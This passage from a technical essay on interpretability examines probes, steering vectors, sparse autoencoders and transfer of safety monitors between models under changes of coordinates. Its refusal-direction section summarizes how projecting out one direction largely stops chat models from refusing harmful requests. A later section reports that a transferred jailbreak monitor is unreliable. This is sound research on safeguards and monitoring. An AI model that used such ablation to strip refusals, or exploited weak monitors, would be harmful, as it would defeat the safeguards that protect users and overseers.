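where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ_W is the covariance within the classes. As λ shrinks, the correction for noise gets stronger, and if Σ_W has an inverse the direction approaches the Fisher discriminant, a standard linear classifier. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. This is a better yardstick than the length of the vector, because no rewriting can change a disturbance in the outputs.

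Probes worked best with λ near the average variance within a class, where their AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times that variance. Steering along the best probe direction changed the model's answers on truthfulness only 21% to 64% as much as steering along Δμ, but on sentiment it worked about as well. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and in 59 of 60 cases the best direction for steering was at least as close to Δμ as the best direction for probing.

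The Fisher discriminant transforms as a readout and Δμ as a displacement, and each task went better with a direction closer to whichever of the two has the matching transformation law. These models use RMSNorm and permit the dot product as a conversion between readouts and displacements, so the architecture doesn't force this result. A more likely reason is that a good probe has to cancel noise. The sentiment result means that reusing a probe is sometimes harmless, but a researcher has to check whether it is.

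Another conversion uses the model's outputs. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe w to a hidden vector "a basic type mismatch". They propose dual steering, which looks for the change in the final hidden vector that reaches a given probe score while disturbing the output probabilities least. For a small change Δ, the disturbance is about ½ΔᵀCΔ, where C is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The small step that disturbs the probabilities least for a given change in probe score is therefore proportional to C⁻¹w.

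Suppose C is [[1,0],[0,4]] and the probe w is (1,1). To raise the probe's score by 0.1, ordinary steering adds (0.05,0.05), which causes a disturbance of 0.00625. Dual steering, which moves along C⁻¹w, adds (0.08,0.02) and raises the score by the same amount with a disturbance of 0.004. The step C⁻¹w is equivariant under every invertible matrix. In practice, C is nearly singular when the model is confident, so Park and colleagues add a multiple of the identity before inverting it, which limits exact equivariance to rotations and reflections.

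Researchers tried to make Gemma-3-4B prefer third-person verbs after a phrase ending in "to build and". Adding the probe vector raised the probability of unrelated tokens such as "to" during steering, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering also preserved unrelated concepts better across their tests. But dual steering applies only to vectors that feed a softmax directly, and researchers usually steer in earlier layers.

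There are at least two good ways to convert a probe's weights w into a direction, and they can give different directions. Σw is the direction hidden vectors move when the concept changes in the data, while C⁻¹w is the direction that raises the probe's score with the least disruption.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the average hidden vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector r at its natural length made chat models refuse harmless requests. Scaling r to a unit vector r̂ and replacing each hidden vector h with h − (r̂·h)r̂ largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. The results held for 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

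Yao and colleagues object that the addition uses a displacement, whose length matters, while the projection uses only the line through r. They accept that each operation is well defined, but argue that neither supports the conclusion drawn from the two together, that there is a single refusal direction.

The projection also needs an inner product to determine how much of r a hidden vector contains. In the toy network, let r = (−1,1), the second hidden vector minus the first, and apply both interventions to the first hidden vector, (1,0). The matrix D maps r to (0,1) and leaves (1,0) unchanged.

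| Intervention | Original network | Output | After D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add r | (0,1) | 3 | (1,1) | 3 |
| Project out r with the dot product | (0.5,0.5) | 2.5 | (1,0) | 2 |

Adding r to the hidden vector has the same effect in both networks, but projecting r out does not. The hidden vector is orthogonal to r only in the reparameterized network, so the projection leaves it unchanged there but changes it in the original.

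I think the obvious reply, that both interventions worked, is mostly right. The architecture of an RMSNorm model doesn't permit D in the residual stream. Under the rewritings it does permit, r becomes cQr and r̂ becomes Qr̂, so both recipes give the same outputs. The experiments also show that adding r is enough to cause refusal and that projecting out the component along r is enough to prevent it. If someone repeated both experiments on a head's value vectors, the purist's objection would apply in full to the projection.

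The word "single" is harder to defend. According to Joshi and colleagues, an intervention of this kind shows that changing the activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because the model lacks an ability. The directions were geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. An invertible change of coordinates could not merge them into one, because it maps different lines to different lines.

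### Which families of probes are closed under a change of coordinates

Rewriting a network turns each linear probe into another linear probe with the same scores. Lee and Kondor asked which other families of probes are closed under every affine change, meaning an invertible matrix followed by a shift. To keep the probes simple, they required each family to be a finite-dimensional vector space of continuous functions. Apart from the family that contains only zero, the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a bias are the degree 1 case.

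Sines and cosines show why so few families qualify. Shifting sin x gives a combination of sin x and cos x, so combinations of those two functions remain combinations of them after any shift. But stretching sin x gives sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, which no finite set of functions can generate. Shifting or stretching a quadratic only changes its coefficients, but the family must include all the quadratic terms because D turns x² into (x + y)², which expands to x² + 2xy + y².

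Some probes that aren't polynomials can also absorb reparameterizations. A probe with one ReLU neuron, ReLU(w·h + b), can absorb any affine change by adjusting w and b. The theorem excludes this family only because the sum of two such probes usually isn't another one. The result also depends on the choice of group. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, a probe that returns a multiple of the vector's length can absorb every permitted rewriting, though it isn't a polynomial. Lee and Kondor derive their affine group from the final readout and note that earlier layers may have other symmetries.

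Lee and Kondor tested quadratic probes on subject-verb agreement. If singular is coded as 1 and plural as −1, the subject and verb agree when the product of their values is 1, and no weighted sum of the two values can detect this. In three Pythia models, they fitted 30 linear probes, applied them to both words and gave the 60 scores to a second probe.

| Model | Linear second probe (AUROC) | Product of two linear functions (AUROC) | Gain in points |
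|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The product probe also includes lower-degree terms. A full quadratic probe scored only 0.819 to 0.872 because it overfitted. Its family is equally invariant, so invariance narrowed the choice of probe but didn't determine which was best. The gain over linear probes was predictable because agreement is quadratic by construction.

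### Moving directions between models

A shared space for probes would let developers train a safety monitor on one model and use it on another. Lee and Kondor fitted 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and discarded every direction in its hidden space that none of the probes responds to. They then ran Qwen and Mistral-7B on the same unlabelled texts and fitted a linear map between the parts the probes respond to. They used no labels from Mistral to build the monitors.

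| Monitor | On Qwen-7B (AUROC) | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to a randomly initialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Four of the five monitors kept most of their accuracy, but the one for jailbreaking was unreliable. Lee and Kondor also used the bank to choose among eight Mistral answers to each prompt. This lowered the share of harmful prompts Mistral complied with from 73.8% to 58.4%, while it refused 5% of benign prompts.

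Discarding the directions that no probe responds to can make a monitor perform worse. With a smaller bank that had no probe for privacy violations, a privacy monitor moved in this way scored 0.677 on Mistral, compared with 0.929 when the researchers aligned the full hidden vectors. Lee and Kondor count the drop as an advantage, because developers can tell from it that the bank doesn't cover the concept.

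Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering vectors between models. They multiplied each steering vector by the linear map from the first model to the second, and each probe by the transpose of the map back from the second model to the first. Similarly, a reparameterization changes displacements by D and readouts by D⁻ᵀ. Each kind of vector transferred well only under its own rule. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC in all 12 tests. The steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12. Nine of the 12 tests were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, so this difference is a tendency at most.

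### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are used to look for features without labels. An encoder turns each hidden vector into thousands of numbers called codes, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each code by its feature's direction and sums the results to reconstruct the hidden vector. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error while keeping the codes sparse, either through a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number to be nonzero (TopK).

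The encoder's weights are readouts and the decoder's directions are displacements, so they transform differently. If hidden vectors h become Dh, multiplying the encoder by D⁻¹ on the right and the decoder by D on the left leaves every code unchanged. A researcher can therefore adapt a finished dictionary to any invertible linear map of the hidden vectors.

Training a new dictionary on the rewritten vectors may give a different result, because the rewriting can change which dictionary has the lower reconstruction loss. Suppose one dictionary misses a hidden vector by (1,0) and another misses it by (0,2). The squared errors are 1 and 4, so the first has the lower loss. If D triples the first coordinate, the errors become 9 and 4, and the second has the lower loss. As Yao and colleagues point out, only rotations and reflections preserve the squared error in every case, so the reconstruction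 loss depends on ordinary lengths and angles.

Dictionaries are usually trained to minimize squared error, which rotations and reflections preserve but other linear reparameterizations can change. This matters little for the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where the only other permitted change is a common scale. Doubling the stream quadruples every squared error, which doesn't affect which TopK dictionary is best. If training also penalizes the size of the codes, with feature directions fixed at length one, that penalty only doubles, so the researcher has to double its strength to compensate. A reparameterization can apply any invertible matrix to value vectors, so it can change which dictionary is best for them.

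Multiplying the codes by an invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the codes' absolute values, removes most of this freedom. For example, rotating the code (1,0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71,0.71), which raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. Only reorderings and sign flips preserve the sum for all codes, and sign flips are ruled out if the codes can't be negative. The penalty therefore makes the latent axes special, as an activation function does for the neuron axes.

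### Dictionaries from different seeds

Even when a loss singles out axes, training may not find the same ones each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

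Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Paulo and Belrose used a different model and a larger dictionary, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older design with a penalty on code size had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

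Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

Although these features rarely reappeared individually, the subspaces they spanned were similar across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. When so many features share a plane, there are many similar ways to write the same vectors as sparse sums. So a researcher may have good evidence for a subspace but not for any one direction in it.

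Reproducibility tests also reveal errors that plausible descriptions do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic explanations of the features could still score well.

This instability arises without reparameterizing the model. All 96 autoencoders were trained on the same hidden vectors from the same weights, so the problem affects a pragmatist who trusts the trained coordinates as much as a purist. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the freedom to rescale a feature's encoder and decoder weights against each other, and part to the independence of the two sets of weights. Its modified autoencoder training improves agreement between seeds without changing the model. Conversely, a dictionary of value vectors could be the same for every seed and still change when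 the attention head is reparameterized.

### What interventions add

Measuring outputs avoids many of these difficulties. Let g(h) be the output that the rest of the network computes from a hidden vector h, and let an intervention replace h with T(h). After a rewriting, the hidden vector is Dh and the rest of the network undoes D before computing g. The matching intervention undoes D, applies T and then applies D again. The output is

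g(D⁻¹DT(D⁻¹Dh)) = g(T(h)),

as before. The argument holds for any reversible change of coordinates, even a nonlinear one.

This requires specifying T fully, including the layer, the tokens, the size of the change and any inner product it uses. In the toy example, the matching intervention sends (1,0) to (1,0.5) in the rewritten network, and the output is 2.5, as in the original. The output was 2 earlier only because we repeated the recipe "project out r with the dot product" instead of transforming the intervention. Whether an intervention is simple can also depend on the coordinates. An intervention that adds a fixed vector still does so after a linear change of coordinates, but after a nonlinear change it may add a different vector for each input.

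An effect on the outputs doesn't identify a unique direction, either. In the toy network, adding (0,1) or (3,−1) to any hidden vector raises the output by 3. After applying D, the two vectors become (1,1) and (2,−1), and both still raise the output by 3. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors in language models have this problem on a large scale, because many changes to a hidden vector barely affect the output. Measuring more outputs narrows the choice. If the toy network had a second output with readout (1,0), adding (0,1) would not change that output, but adding (3,−1) would raise it by 3.
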